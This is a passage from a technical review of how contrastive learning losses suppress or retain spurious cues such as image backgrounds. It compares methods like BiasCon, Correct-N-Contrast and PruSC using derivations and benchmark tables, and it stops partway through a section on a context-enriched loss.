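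The third condition is that the remaining features vary enough to fill the sphere without the cue, and two classes alone do not. Suppose the embedding is a circle, and the loss treats images of the same class as positives but compares only images with the same background. An encoder could put waterbirds on water at the right of the circle and landbirds on water at the left, with waterbirds on land at the top and landbirds on land at the bottom. In every comparison, the positives coincide and the negatives are as far away as possible, so no encoder has a lower loss. But among waterbirds alone, a linear probe could identify the background perfectly. A classifier that had learned to separate left from right using birds on water could not tell the two classes apart on land.

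Even when all the assumptions hold, the encoder can map the same bird to a different point on each background. The proof constructs the encoder separately for each background, so the encoder can rotate the sphere differently on land than on water. The overall distributions still match, which satisfies the definition of suppression, but a bird classifier trained mainly on one background could fail on the other. Comparisons within a single background can't prevent this, because they never require a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land to be close.

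Real networks fall between the two predictions. *Conditional Contrastive Learning* (Tsai, Ma and colleagues, 2021) trained speech encoders on 100 hours of recordings from 251 speakers. The positives were earlier and later parts of the same recording. In the standard version, the negatives came from other recordings. In the conditional version, they came from the same speaker, so the voice couldn't separate positives from negatives. A linear classifier identified the speaker from the conditional version's representation with 72.0% accuracy, compared with 93.4% for the standard version. A second conditional version, which also gave the speaker's identity to the function that compares two representations, scored 71.2%.

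Guessing among 251 speakers would give about 0.4% accuracy, so most of the voice information remained. Accuracy on phonemes, the sounds that make up words, hardly changed (63.6% before, 63.8% and 64.3% after). The voice information may have survived partly because speech sounds and voices share acoustic properties, so an encoder can't easily represent one without the other.

Tonmoy (2026), in *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, studied a model that matches audio clips to captions and had already learned the shared feature, spoken words, well. After training on a large amount of speech, it recognised spoken keywords with 89.4% accuracy but emotions with only 21.1%. Tonmoy then trained it briefly on 7,442 clips in which actors speak the same twelve sentences in six emotions, so the words did little to separate positives from negatives. Emotion accuracy rose to 50.8%, while keyword accuracy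 fell only to 84.5%. The model mostly kept its ability to recognise words, as the zero gradient in the triplet model would suggest, though 150 training steps may have been too few to remove it.

Another test by Tonmoy shows that a feature can be present in the data and still go unlearned. Training on 29,428 clips whose captions all mention a vocal emotion or sound left emotion accuracy unchanged, because the model could tell captions such as "a man yelling, ducks nearby" apart by their scenes. When Tonmoy kept the same audio but reduced the captions so that they differed only in emotion, accuracy rose by 8.9 points. Bird shape can likewise go unlearned if the background already separates nearly every positive from nearly every negative.

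### Which features lose out in experiments

Most experiments on feature suppression use self-supervised training, which is an extreme case of the triplet model. The positive is a copy of the anchor, so it has the same cue unless the augmentation changes it. When the cue is unchanged, each triplet either rewards it or is neutral, and none penalises it.

Robinson and colleagues used Trifeature, a set of 100,000 generated images covering every combination of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. They trained ResNet-18 encoders with SimCLR, a self-supervised method based on InfoNCE, and left out colour augmentation so that colour stayed informative. They used linear probes to test for each feature.

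Among 33 encoders with different settings, those with a lower InfoNCE loss tended to make fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. Seven encoders trained on photographs of objects with handwritten digits pasted over them showed the same pattern, with fewer errors on digits but more on objects as the loss fell. Robinson and colleagues computed every loss at a temperature of 0.5, which may favour encoders trained at high temperatures. Those encoders also tended to learn colour best, so this choice could explain part of the correlation.

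In the same experiments, making comparisons harder, either by lowering the temperature or by sampling more negatives that resemble the anchor, improved how well the encoder represented shape and texture but worsened how well it represented colour. The second proposition suggests why. If an encoder relies on colour, its hardest negatives are images of the same colour as the anchor, and concentrating on them comes close to holding colour constant. This is useful for removing a spurious cue, but the same mechanism can discard a core feature once the network has learned it. Robinson and colleagues therefore propose implicit feature modification, a change to the loss meant to retain several features at once.

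*Learning the Unlearned* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) gives exact figures for two self-supervised methods. CIFAR-MNIST images combine a photograph with a digit in an extra channel. Guessing would score 10% on every task.

| Dataset and feature | SimCLR | MoCo-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trifeature, colour | 100% | 100% |
| Trifeature, texture | 92% | 99% |
| Trifeature, shape | 44% | 85% |
| CIFAR-MNIST, digit | 99% | 98% |
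| CIFAR-MNIST, object | 10% | 77% |

One method trains in stages, and each stage after the first draws negatives only from images that the previous stages grouped with the anchor. Because these negatives share the features already learned, the new encoder has to find other features to tell them apart from the anchor. The method concatenates the representations from all stages so that the earlier features are not lost.

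Shape at 44% isn't suppressed by Robinson and colleagues' definition, because a representation with the same distribution for every shape would allow only 10%. It is suppressed by the broader definition in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026), which covers any feature that a linear readout can't recover without error. That paper points out that the information may still be in the representation in a form that a linear readout can't use. A low probe score is therefore weaker evidence that a cue is gone than it may seem, since a non-linear classifier could still find it.

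In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) varied how conspicuous the competing feature was by placing two digits on each image, one always 20 pixels wide and the other between 20 and 80. The table shows how well a linear classifier recognised the 20-pixel digit afterwards.

| Width of the other digit | Trained with labels | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
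| 20 pixels | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% |
| 40 pixels | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.3% |
| 50 pixels | 99.2% | 96.5% | 87.5% |
| 60 pixels | 99.1% | 88.5% | 24.9% |
| 80 pixels | 99.0% | 39.9% | 20.3% |

An untrained network classified the small digit with about 17% accuracy, so at the higher temperature SimCLR had learned almost nothing about that digit once the other was three times as wide. Accuracy on the larger digit stayed above 97% throughout. The small digit was equally visible in all these images, so accuracy on it fell because of competition from the larger digit. Training with labels prevented this drop here, but a label that a spurious cue also predicts would give less protection.

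In another experiment, Chen, Luo and Li attached a random number to each image as extra channels that augmentation left alone. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 random bits made the network ignore the image completely. So few are enough because telling one image from the other 1,023 in a batch of 1,024 takes only about ten bits, and once the random number provides them, the image can add little. Each further bit doubles the batch size needed for the image to add much again, so 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images.

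Class labels further reduce the information the network needs. With two balanced classes, separating positives from negatives takes one bit. A background that matches the class 95% of the time supplies 0.71 bits, leaving 0.29 to come from the bird's features. Unlike a random number, though, the background is misleading for some images. These images produce triplets that penalise reliance on the background, which pushes the network to learn the remaining information.

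### How the final classifier uses what remains

In the two-feature model, a weak cue does no harm by itself. The core feature is free of noise and separates the classes perfectly, so the best classifier can ignore the cue. The situation changes when birds are sometimes hard to recognise. Suppose the core coordinate is $x_c = w_c c$ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, while the cue coordinate remains exact. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy on plenty of data, the log-odds of the class approach

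$$\log\frac{P(c=+1 \mid x)}{P(c=-1 \mid x)} = \frac{2w_c x_c}{\sigma^2} + s\,\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

The second term is the cue's contribution, and it doesn't contain $w_s$. At $\rho = 0.95$ it is +2.94 or −2.94, however small the contrastive loss has made the cue coordinate, because the classifier can compensate with a larger weight. That weight is about 10 when $w_s = 0.3$ and about 100 when $w_s = 0.03$. In practice, a penalty on large weights, a short training run or noise in the cue coordinate would reduce the cue's contribution. The term disappears if the classifier's own training data have $\rho = 0.5$, even if the representation encodes the cue perfectly.

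Using the cue can greatly reduce accuracy on cue-conflicting examples. If $w_c = 1.5\sigma$, a classifier that uses only the core feature is right 93.3% of the time in every group. The classifier above averages 97.9% on new data with the same correlation, with 99.3% on cue-aligned examples and 69.8% on cue-conflicting ones. Minimizing cross-entropy favors this classifier because its average loss is lower.

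Park and colleagues tested the two-stage SupCon method on CelebA with a ResNet-18, training the final classifier on the same correlated data as the encoder. They measured the equalised-odds gap, which compares how often the classifier predicts each label for people of the same true class but different gender or age. A gap of zero means predictions don't depend on the attribute once the class is known.

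| Label to predict | Sensitive attribute | Gap with cross-entropy | Gap with SupCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness | Gender | 27.8 | 30.5 |
| Attractiveness | Age | 16.8 | 21.7 |
| Big nose | Gender | 17.6 | 20.7 |
| Big nose | Age | 14.7 | 16.9 |
| Bags under eyes | Gender | 15.0 | 20.8 |
| Bags under eyes | Age | 12.7 | 10.8 |

SupCon had the larger gap in five of these six tasks, although its accuracy was within a point of cross-entropy's. In three other tasks that combined several labels or attributes, its gap was smaller by 0.4 to 7.2 points. The results show that freezing the encoder and discarding the projection network don't keep the cue out of the predictions, but they don't show that SupCon is generally worse than cross-entropy.

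In a two-dimensional plot of the SupCon representations, the faces separated by gender as well as by attractiveness. The smaller groups lay closer to the opposite class than the larger groups did, so we would expect a classifier trained mostly on the larger groups to make its errors there. Such plots distort distances, so the measured gaps are stronger evidence.

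## Can choosing the pairs remove the cue?

When 95% of each class has its usual background, fewer than 5% of random triplets reduce the cue's weight in the two-feature model. Several methods therefore select such triplets, matching each anchor with a positive from the same class that has a different cue and a negative from another class that has the same cue.

If every triplet follows this rule, the loss in the model is

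$$L = \max\left(0,\; m - 4w_c^2 + 4w_s^2\right)$$

and training reduces $w_s$ from the first step. With the same starting point as before ($w_s = 0.3$, $w_c = 0.1$ and a margin of 1), training ends at $w_c \approx 0.50$ and $w_s \approx 0.06$, whereas random triplets left $w_s$ at about 0.30. Training again stops at the margin, so some of the cue remains and the final classifier could still amplify it.

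The rule also needs examples that conflict with the cue, and a dataset may have very few. Waterbirds has only 56 images of waterbirds on land to serve as positives for more than 1,000 images of waterbirds on water.

### When the training data have cue labels

Hong and Yang (2021), in *Unbiased Classification Through Bias-Contrastive and Bias-Balanced Learning*, built the rule for positives into SupCon. Their BiasCon loss for one anchor is

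$$L = -\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J} \log q_j$$

where $J$ is the set of examples in the batch with the anchor's class but a different cue, and $q_j$ is the same share as in SupCon. Every other example stays in the denominator, including those with the anchor's class and cue, so these now act as negatives. In the invented batch used earlier, SupCon pushed the anchor away from the other waterbird on water with a weight of 0.45. BiasCon raises this to 0.95 and pulls the anchor towards the waterbird on land with a weight of almost 1.

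Barbano and colleagues object that BiasCon separates negatives only from different-cue positives. Hong and Yang compensate by adding a cross-entropy term, weighted at 0.01 in most experiments, that treats all examples of a class alike. When they trained the encoder with BiasCon alone and fitted the classifier afterwards, accuracy on Biased-MNIST at ρ = 0.999 fell from 94.5% to 85.4%.

A random batch may contain no different-cue positives. Hong and Yang therefore draw a separate batch for BiasCon, selecting each example with probability proportional to $1/p(\text{cue} \mid \text{class})$, up to a cap. With this cap, they draw a Biased-MNIST image with an unusual colour about ten times as often as one with the usual colour. At ρ = 0.999, this raises the chance that a batch of 64 images contains a cue-conflicting one from about 6% to 47%.

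The table compares their results with two runs that leave out this oversampling and the added image augmentation, one from Hong and Yang's appendix and one from Barbano and colleagues.

| ρ in training | Cross-entropy | BiasCon | BiasCon without the extras, Hong and Yang | BiasCon without the extras, Barbano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 11.8% | 94.5% | 86.6% | 15.1% |
| 0.997 | 62.5% | 97.0% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
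| 0.995 | 79.5% | 97.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% |
| 0.99 | 90.8% | 97.7% | 97.6% | 97.7% |

The two reruns agree well except at ρ = 0.999, where they differ by more than 70 points. The missing extras can't explain this, since both runs lack them. The weight on cross-entropy may be one reason. When a batch contains no cue-conflicting image, $J$ is empty for every anchor and only cross-entropy, which favours the colour, trains the network. Hong and Yang also picked the best epoch using 10,000 validation images with random colours, which include far more cue-conflicting images than the 60 or so in the training set.

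On photographs of faces, the benefit of BiasCon is harder to separate from the benefit of having cue labels. Hong and Yang also tested BiasBal, which has no pairs and only corrects cross-entropy for how often each class occurs with each cue. These are the accuracies on cue-conflicting test images:

| Label to predict | Cue | Ordinary network | BiasCon | BiasBal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | Gender | 59.0% | 85.1% | 87.4% |
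| Heavy makeup | Gender | 55.2% | 61.3% | 57.5% |
| Gender | Race | 79.1% | 88.8% | 89.9% |
| Gender | Age | 46.5% | 61.7% | 76.7% |

BiasBal did better in three of the four tasks, so much of the improvement over the ordinary network may need no contrastive loss.

Hong and Yang tried other pair rules on Biased-MNIST. Restricting only the negatives, to other digits on the anchor's colour, gave 11.6% accuracy at ρ = 0.999 and 35.7% at ρ = 0.99, far below cross-entropy's 90.8%. Such negatives are rare, and nearly all the positives still share the anchor's colour. Restricting only the positives, to the same digit on another colour, gave 81.2% and 85.9%, so most of the benefit came from the positives.

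### When only the kind of cue is known

SoftCon, also by Hong and Yang, replaces cue labels with a helper network that can only see the cue. For Biased-MNIST, they use a network with filters one pixel wide, which can detect a pixel's colour but not the shape of a digit. All examples of the anchor's class are positives, but each has a weight:

$$L = -\frac{1}{\sum_{p \in P} d_p}\sum_{p \in P} d_p \log q_p$$

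Here $d_p$ is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the anchor and example $p$ in the helper's representation. A positive with a similar colour therefore gets little weight. If the helper placed same-colour images at one point and all others at the same distance from it, SoftCon would be identical to BiasCon.

SoftCon scored 65.0% at ρ = 0.999 and 95.2% at ρ = 0.99, compared with 11.8% and 88.9% for an ordinary network. On a nine-class version of ImageNet with texture as the cue, accuracy averaged over texture groups rose only from 92.7% to 94.1%.

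*SpurCon* needs a few cue labels instead of a special network. An expert marks the cue in ten examples per group. The method averages their representations from a pretrained encoder for each cue value, then assigns every other image the cue value with the nearest average. Its loss is SupCon with three sets of weighted positives. Images that share the anchor's class and identity but have a different cue get a weight of 4, images that share all three get 2, and the rest of the class gets 1. Identity means the same patient in medical images and the same species on Waterbirds.

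The paper compares this loss with plain SupCon on a generated dataset where shapes are the classes and patterned backgrounds are the cue. Using the true cue labels, worst-group accuracy was 61.2% with SupCon, 60.3% with equal weights for the three sets, and 80.7% with the unequal weights. The gain was smaller on real images, where the fairest comparison is with a logistic regression that uses the same pretrained representations and estimated cue labels and gives rare groups more weight. *SpurCon* improved on its worst-group accuracy by 7.7 points on Waterbirds, 6.4 on ISIC 2020 skin images, and 2.0 on CheXpert chest X-rays.

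### Guessing the cue from an ordinary network

Correct-N-Contrast, by Zhang and colleagues, needs no cue labels for the training data. It relies on the fact that an ERM network often predicts the class that usually goes with the cue. If the network calls a waterbird a landbird, the bird is probably on land. The method has five steps:

1. Train an ERM network with a strong penalty on large weights or for only a short time, so that it can't memorise the cue-conflicting examples. Record its prediction for every training example. Clustering the network's representations into as many clusters as there are classes gives another estimate of the cue, which worked better.
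2. Choose anchors that this network classified correctly, which are presumably cue-aligned.
3. For each anchor, choose positives with the same label but a different prediction, and negatives with a different label but the same prediction.
4. Swap the roles, so that a positive becomes the anchor and gets positives and negatives by the same rule.
5. Train a new network on a weighted sum of a supervised contrastive loss and cross-entropy over the examples in the batch.

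Step 4 swaps in a new anchor so that the comparisons run in both directions. If the original anchor is a waterbird on water, the new anchor is a waterbird on land, and its negatives are landbirds on land. Without the swap, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.5% to 85.2%.

The ERM predictions matched the true cue for 94.7% of images on Waterbirds and 84.0% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the class label alone does about as well, matching the background in 95% of the training images. The method depends on finding the other 5%, and overall accuracy doesn't show how many of those the network finds.

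The pairing rule also changes the examples used to compute the cross-entropy loss. With two classes and as many negatives as positives, each batch contains about equal numbers from all four estimated groups, so there is little correlation between cue and class even without the contrastive term. On the coloured digits, where ordinary ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, Correct-N-Contrast reached 70.4% with a contrastive weight of only 0.2, and 77.4% with a weight of 0.8. This suggests that batch composition accounts for a good part of the improvement.

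### What better alignment guarantees

Zhang and colleagues measure how far apart a network places two groups of the same class. For training examples $G$ and $G'$ from the two groups, the alignment loss is their average distance:

$$L_{align}(G, G') = \frac{1}{|G||G'|}\sum_{x \in G}\sum_{x' \in G'} \|f(x) - f(x')\|$$

Let $L_{align}(y)$ be the largest such value between any two groups of class $y$. Their theorem says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every class satisfies

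$$L_{worst}(y) - L_{avg}(y) \leq B C_1 L_{align}(y) + \max_g C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\log(k/\delta)}{n_g}}$$

The left side is the gap between the loss on the class's worst group and the class's average loss. On the right, $B$ limits the size of the final layer's weights, $C_1$ limits how fast the loss changes with the layer's output, $C_2$ is the largest possible loss, $k$ is the number of groups in the class, and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$.

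The first term arises because the final layer is linear. If two representations are a distance $d$ apart, their outputs differ by at most $Bd$, and their losses by at most $BC_1d$. Averaging $d$ over all pairs gives the alignment loss. The second term accounts for the difference between a group's training examples and the population they come from.

That second term is large when a group is small. With 56 waterbirds on land, two groups and 95% confidence, it equals $0.73\,C_2$. Even if the two groups of waterbirds had identical representations in training, the bound would allow a gap of 73% of the largest possible loss. Ordinary cross-entropy is unbounded, so the theorem applies only if the loss is capped.

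Another problem is that the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes that the network doesn't depend on the examples being averaged. But the network was trained on those examples and may have memorised them, so close alignment in training may fail to carry over to new images, as happened in the earlier linear example.

The theorem also does not bound the average loss. A network that maps every image to the same point has perfect alignment and no gap between the groups of a class, but it can't classify anything. Zhang and colleagues extend the bound to the worst group over all classes, and this version includes the average loss divided by the share of the rarest class. On Waterbirds, dividing by that share multiplies the average loss by about 4.3.

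Their experiments show the value of the negatives. When they minimised the alignment loss directly instead of the contrastive loss, the distance between groups on Waterbirds shrank to about a third. Worst-group accuracy hardly changed (88.9% against 88.5%), but average accuracy fell from 90.9% to 82.3%. The estimated information about the background also rose from 0.002 to 0.33, so bringing the groups closer had not removed the cue. On CelebA, the contrastive loss gave higher worst-group and average accuracy.

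### Results of Correct-N-Contrast

The table compares Correct-N-Contrast with ERM, JTT and Group DRO. JTT trains a second network with extra weight on the examples the first network misclassified, while Group DRO uses true group labels to minimise the loss on the worst group.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst | CelebA, average | CivilComments, worst | CivilComments, average |
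|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.6% | 97.3% | 47.7% | 94.9% | 58.6% | 92.1% |
| JTT | 83.8% | 89.3% | 81.5% | 88.1% | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 88.5% | 90.9% | 88.8% | 89.9% | 68.9% | 81.7% |
| Group DRO | 89.9% | 92.0% | 88.9% | 93.9% | 69.8% | 89.0% |

On the two image datasets, Correct-N-Contrast came within 1.4 points of Group DRO's worst-group accuracy without using group labels in training. Its average accuracy was 5 to 10 points lower than ERM's on all three datasets. The tradeoff was worst on CivilComments, where JTT had about the same worst-group accuracy and a much higher average. Zhang and colleagues still use cue labels in the validation set to choose settings.

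They also removed the sampling rules one at a time. "Prediction" in this table means the initial ERM network's prediction, and the last two columns give the estimated information about the cue in the final representation.

| Positives | Negatives | Waterbirds, worst | CelebA, worst | Waterbirds, cue information | CelebA, cue information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | Other class | 62.3% | 61.5% | 0.48 | 0.32 |
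| Same class, other prediction | Other class | 82.2% | 79.2% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Same class, other prediction | Same prediction, any class | 86.1% | 75.0% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Same class, other prediction | Other class, same prediction | 88.5% | 88.8% | 0.002 | 0.15 |

Choosing the positives by cue added 18 to 20 points, and also choosing the negatives by cue added another 6 to 10. This agrees with Hong and Yang's finding that the positives matter most. On CelebA, the full method still left a fair amount of gender information in the representation, although some of it may come from hair colour.

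### How wrong can the guess be?

Replacing the guessed cue with the true one raised the worst-group accuracy of Correct-N-Contrast by 1.6 points on Waterbirds, 0.4 on CelebA and 3.2 on the coloured digits. The guesses therefore cost little on these datasets. To test larger errors, Zhang and colleagues started from the true colours of the digits and replaced each one at random with probability $p$. These are the worst-group accuracies:

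| $p$ | JTT | Correct-N-Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 80.6% |
| 0.01 | 70.2% | 76.5% |
| 0.1 | 53.8% | 61.3% |
| 0.25 | 43.6% | 53.2% |

A little noise in the colour labels does a lot of damage because only 0.5% of these images are real conflicts, meaning that their colour is unusual for their class. If one colour label in a hundred is replaced by a random choice among the five colours, about 0.8% of all images become false conflicts, which outnumber the real ones. At $p$ = 0.25, about 98% of the supposed conflicts are false. Correct-N-Contrast still reached 53.2%, perhaps because even a positive with a false colour label is an image of the right class.

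Real errors are rarely this random. Hong and Yang tested SoftCon with helpers that had larger filters and could learn shapes as well as colours. At ρ = 0.999, accuracy fell from 65.0% to between 41% and 48%, still far above an ordinary network's 11.8%. But at a more moderate correlation of ρ = 0.99, SoftCon with the two weakest helpers did worse than an ordinary network, with about 85% accuracy against 89%.

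*SpurCon* shows a similar risk on ISIC 2020. Random errors in 20% of the estimated cue labels lowered its worst-group accuracy from 65.0% to 54.7%. The weighted logistic regression reached 58.6%, but it used the uncorrupted estimates.

Distances in a representation can also fail to reveal the cue. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) tested two scores based on such distances for picking out cue-conflicting examples. On three harder datasets, including CivilComments, both scores were about as good as random choice, even after fine-tuning the representations. Correct-N-Contrast and SoftCon use different scores, but those also rely on the cue shaping the representation.

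### Pairs from clusters

Correct-N-Contrast needs an ERM network that makes mistakes on its training data, but a fully trained network may make almost none. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) avoids this problem by clustering the representations of a network with about 99% training accuracy. On CelebA with eight clusters, 97.3% of images matched the most common gender in their cluster, and 97.0% matched its most common hair colour.

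For each anchor, Le and colleagues take positives from the same class but a different cluster, and negatives from the same cluster regardless of class. Many negatives therefore belong to the anchor's class, as in BiasCon. Restricting the negatives to other classes worked less well, which they attribute to the clusters containing few images of other classes.

Their method, PruSC, uses these pairs to learn which of the network's weights to remove, rather than to retrain the weights. It does this with the contrastive loss, cross-entropy and a penalty on the number of weights kept. After removing about half the weights, it fine-tunes the smaller network on a balanced subset of the data. This subset includes every image in a cluster dominated by another class, since such images probably conflict with the cue.

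Worst-group accuracy rose from 49.7% to 89.7% on CelebA, but only from 74.9% to 82.5% on Waterbirds. Unlike Correct-N-Contrast, PruSC used no cue labels for validation. Le and colleagues point out that the Waterbirds validation set has equal numbers of each background within each class, which helps methods that tune their settings on it.

On CelebA, they also tested the parts of the method separately:

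| Weights removed | Contrastive loss during removal | Worst-group accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.9% |
| About half | No | 41.8% |
| About half | Yes | 89.6% |

Fine-tuning on the balanced subset accounts for much of the gain, and the contrastive pairs add about 11 points. Using the true gender labels instead of clusters gave 84.8%, so knowing one cue exactly was no advantage here. The results became unstable with fewer than eight clusters because the clusters mixed the groups.

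*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and Ren, 2025) presents a related method that looks for spurious features in how samples spread out or cluster in the representation. The method neutralises those features by grouping samples, then trains a transformation to match the result. Li and colleagues report worst-group accuracy more than 20 points above ERM's.

### Hard mining as a way to find the pairs

Triplet training can find suitable pairs without labels or a helper network. In the two-feature model, if $w_s$ isn't zero, the farthest positive has a different cue and the nearest negative has the same cue. Batch-hard mining picks these two, so it selects a triplet that penalises the cue whenever the batch contains one. The same holds for any network with the ordering that Barbano and colleagues describe.

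This makes such triplets much more common. Hermans and colleagues used batches of 72 images. If half of such a batch came from each class and 95% of the images were on their usual background, about 70% of the cue-aligned anchors would have both a different-cue positive and a same-cue negative. If 99.9% were on their usual background, only about 0.1% of those anchors would.

Other mining strategies lose this benefit. If the network relies mainly on the cue, a same-cue negative lies closer to the anchor than a different-cue positive. Semi-hard mining accepts only negatives farther from the anchor than the positive, so it would skip the same-cue negatives needed here. Easy positive mining picks the nearest positive, which normally shares the anchor's cue. Combining this positive with the nearest negative gives a triplet in which the cue cancels.

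Hard mining also adapts as the network changes. If the cue loses its influence on the distances, mining selects pairs by other differences, whereas Correct-N-Contrast keeps its initial guesses. But on real images, the farthest positive may be far away because of an odd pose, a rare species or a wrong label. This argument is based on the model's distances, so an experiment on data with a known cue is needed to show how often mining finds the right pairs.

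### Missing groups and several cues

If the cue matches the class in every training example, no positives have a different cue and no negatives have the same one, so neither better guesses nor harder mining can find the required pairs.

Choosing the pairs is more promising if the cue varies within at least one class. Le and colleagues tested PruSC on skin images from the ISIC archive, where nearly half of the benign cases have coloured patches and none of the malignant cases do. They created the missing test group by digitally adding patches to malignant images. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 34.4% and PruSC's was 75.1%. Benign images with patches can still be paired with benign images without them, which may be how the network learns to ignore the patches.

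When the training data has too few examples of some groups, or none, the missing information has to come from elsewhere. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) addresses missing groups by using a broader label for each class, such as "bird" for waterbirds. *SAGE* (2026), which isn't a contrastive method, identifies scarce groups by clustering and fine-tunes an image generator to create more examples of them. It reports worst-group accuracies of 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA.

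Choosing pairs by one cue does nothing about a second. Suppose the photographs also have a watermark that matches the class 95% of the time, independently of the background once the class is known. If all triplets follow the rule for backgrounds, the average loss early in training is

$$m - 4w_c^2 + 4w_s^2 - 3.24\,w_u^2$$

where $w_u$ is the weight of the watermark. The background's weight shrinks, but the watermark's grows 81% as fast as the core feature's relative to its size, just as it would with random triplets.

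Clusters could in principle pick up several cues at once. Le and colleagues tested six attributes on CelebA, including gender, beards, makeup and age, and PruSC improved accuracy on the smallest group for all of them. For beards, that accuracy rose from 42.3% to 92.1%. But Group DRO, trained with labels for gender alone, also reached 86.0% for beards because beards and gender overlap strongly, so the test provides little evidence about independent cues. For age, PruSC lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.2% to 82.0%.

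### Wrong labels that look like conflicts

A landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" looks just like a cue-conflicting example, because an ERM network will predict "landbird" for it. If 2% of the labels on Waterbirds were wrong, about 70 landbirds on land would be labelled as waterbirds, more than the 56 real waterbirds on land. Correct-N-Contrast would then use them as positives and pull waterbirds towards landbirds. This is worse than guessing the cue wrongly, which leaves the positive in the right class.

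*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for methods that select examples by their loss or by an initial network's errors. One existing remedy corrects each label using the example's nearest neighbours, but according to Jo and colleagues, it works much less well when the wrong labels are concentrated in the minority groups. Their own method compares each class's training examples with a small validation set that has correct labels and known groups, and gives more weight to those that resemble the minority groups. Because it doesn't select examples by their errors, it is less sensitive to wrong labels, but it again requires someone to identify the cue and label it.

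## Can changing the loss itself remove the cue?

One can choose pairs by class as usual, instead of selecting special pairs, and change what the loss computes from them. Some changes make the comparisons stricter without using information about the cue. Others add a penalty based on each example's cue value. In the experiments so far, the penalties have had much larger effects.

### Stricter comparisons

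Barbano and colleagues' ε-SupInfoNCE loss drops SupCon's extra condition that all positives be equally similar to the anchor. For one anchor, it is

$$L = -\sum_{p \in P} \log \frac{e^{s_p/\tau}}{e^{s_p/\tau - \epsilon} + \sum_{n \in N} e^{s_n/\tau}}$$

The denominator contains only one positive at a time, along with all the negatives. The margin $\epsilon$ makes the loss keep separating a positive from the negatives even after the positive is more similar to the anchor than they are.

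The invented batch from the SupCon explanation shows what this changes. The anchor is a waterbird on water, and the temperature is 0.1. In the table, a plus sign means a pull towards the anchor and a minus sign means a push away. The ε-SupInfoNCE weights are divided by the number of positives, as in SupCon.

| Example | SupCon | ε-SupInfoNCE, ε = 0 | ε-SupInfoNCE, infinite ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water (positive) | −0.450 | +0.024 | +0.500 |
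| Waterbird on land (positive) | +0.498 | +0.476 | +0.500 |
| Landbird on water (negative) | −0.047 | −0.499 | −0.998 |
| Landbird on land (negative) | −0.0001 | −0.001 | −0.002 |

With a waterbird on water as the anchor, ε-SupInfoNCE leaves the other waterbird on water out of the denominator when it computes the term for the waterbird on land. It therefore pushes the landbird on water away from the anchor about ten times as hard as SupCon does. The waterbird on land (a positive) and the landbird on water (a negative) are the examples that penalise reliance on the background. But if the batch contains no waterbird on land, the only positive is already close to the anchor, and the loss produces very little movement.

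This fits the modest advantage that ε-SupInfoNCE had over ε-SupCon on Biased-MNIST. The change also helps a little on ordinary data. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SupCon scored 82.0%, ε-SupCon 82.8% and ε-SupInfoNCE 83.3%.

Implicit feature modification, by Robinson and colleagues, starts from a different idea but leads to a similar loss. If an encoder relies on colour, the anchor's vector $v$ mostly represents colour. Subtracting a little of $v$ from the positive and adding a little to each negative should then make colour less useful for telling them apart, so the encoder has to find other features. The modified vectors are

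$$v_p - \varepsilon v \quad \text{and} \quad v_n + \varepsilon v$$

Among all changes of size $\varepsilon$, these raise the loss most. They also have a simple effect on the formula, because they lower the positive's similarity by $\varepsilon$ and raise every negative's by $\varepsilon$:

$$L_\varepsilon = -\log \frac{e^{(s_p-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s_p-\varepsilon)/\tau} + \sum_n e^{(s_n+\varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

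The network trains on the average of this loss and ordinary InfoNCE, which takes no extra computation. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{-\varepsilon/\tau}$ shows that $L_\varepsilon$ is InfoNCE with a margin of $2\varepsilon$ between the similarities. With one positive, $L_\varepsilon$ therefore differs from Barbano and colleagues' margin loss only by a constant.

The margin makes the network keep working on comparisons it has nearly solved. In the invented batch, suppose the waterbird on water is the only positive. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the pull towards that positive rises from 0.05 to 0.27. But all negatives gain the same factor, so the landbird on water becomes no more important relative to the landbird on land. The method therefore makes every feature now in use less sufficient, without singling out the cue.

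To see what the perturbation does, Robinson and colleagues found the real images closest to the perturbed vectors. As $\varepsilon$ grew, the image closest to the positive for a car photo changed to a different car, then to one with another colour and pose, and finally to another type of vehicle.

On Trifeature, implicit feature modification improved the linear probes for colour, shape and texture at all three temperatures tested. It therefore avoided the trade-off that harder comparisons had produced. On ImageNet-100, accuracy rose from 80.4% to between 80.7% and 81.1%, depending on $\varepsilon$. On lung scans from the COPDGene study, the share of variance explained in one measure of lung function rose from 0.566 to 0.615, though results on several classification tasks barely changed.

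All these networks trained without class labels, and none of the tests measured worst-group accuracy. The Trifeature result also suggests that changing the loss does not remove the cue, since colour became easier to read from the representation along with the other features. The change addresses feature suppression, so a classifier trained afterwards on correlated data would have better core features available, but it could still use the cue.

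### The context-enriched loss

Deng and Yang's context-enriched loss, called ConTeX, is also contrastive. It has two parts, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. For one anchor, the larger part is

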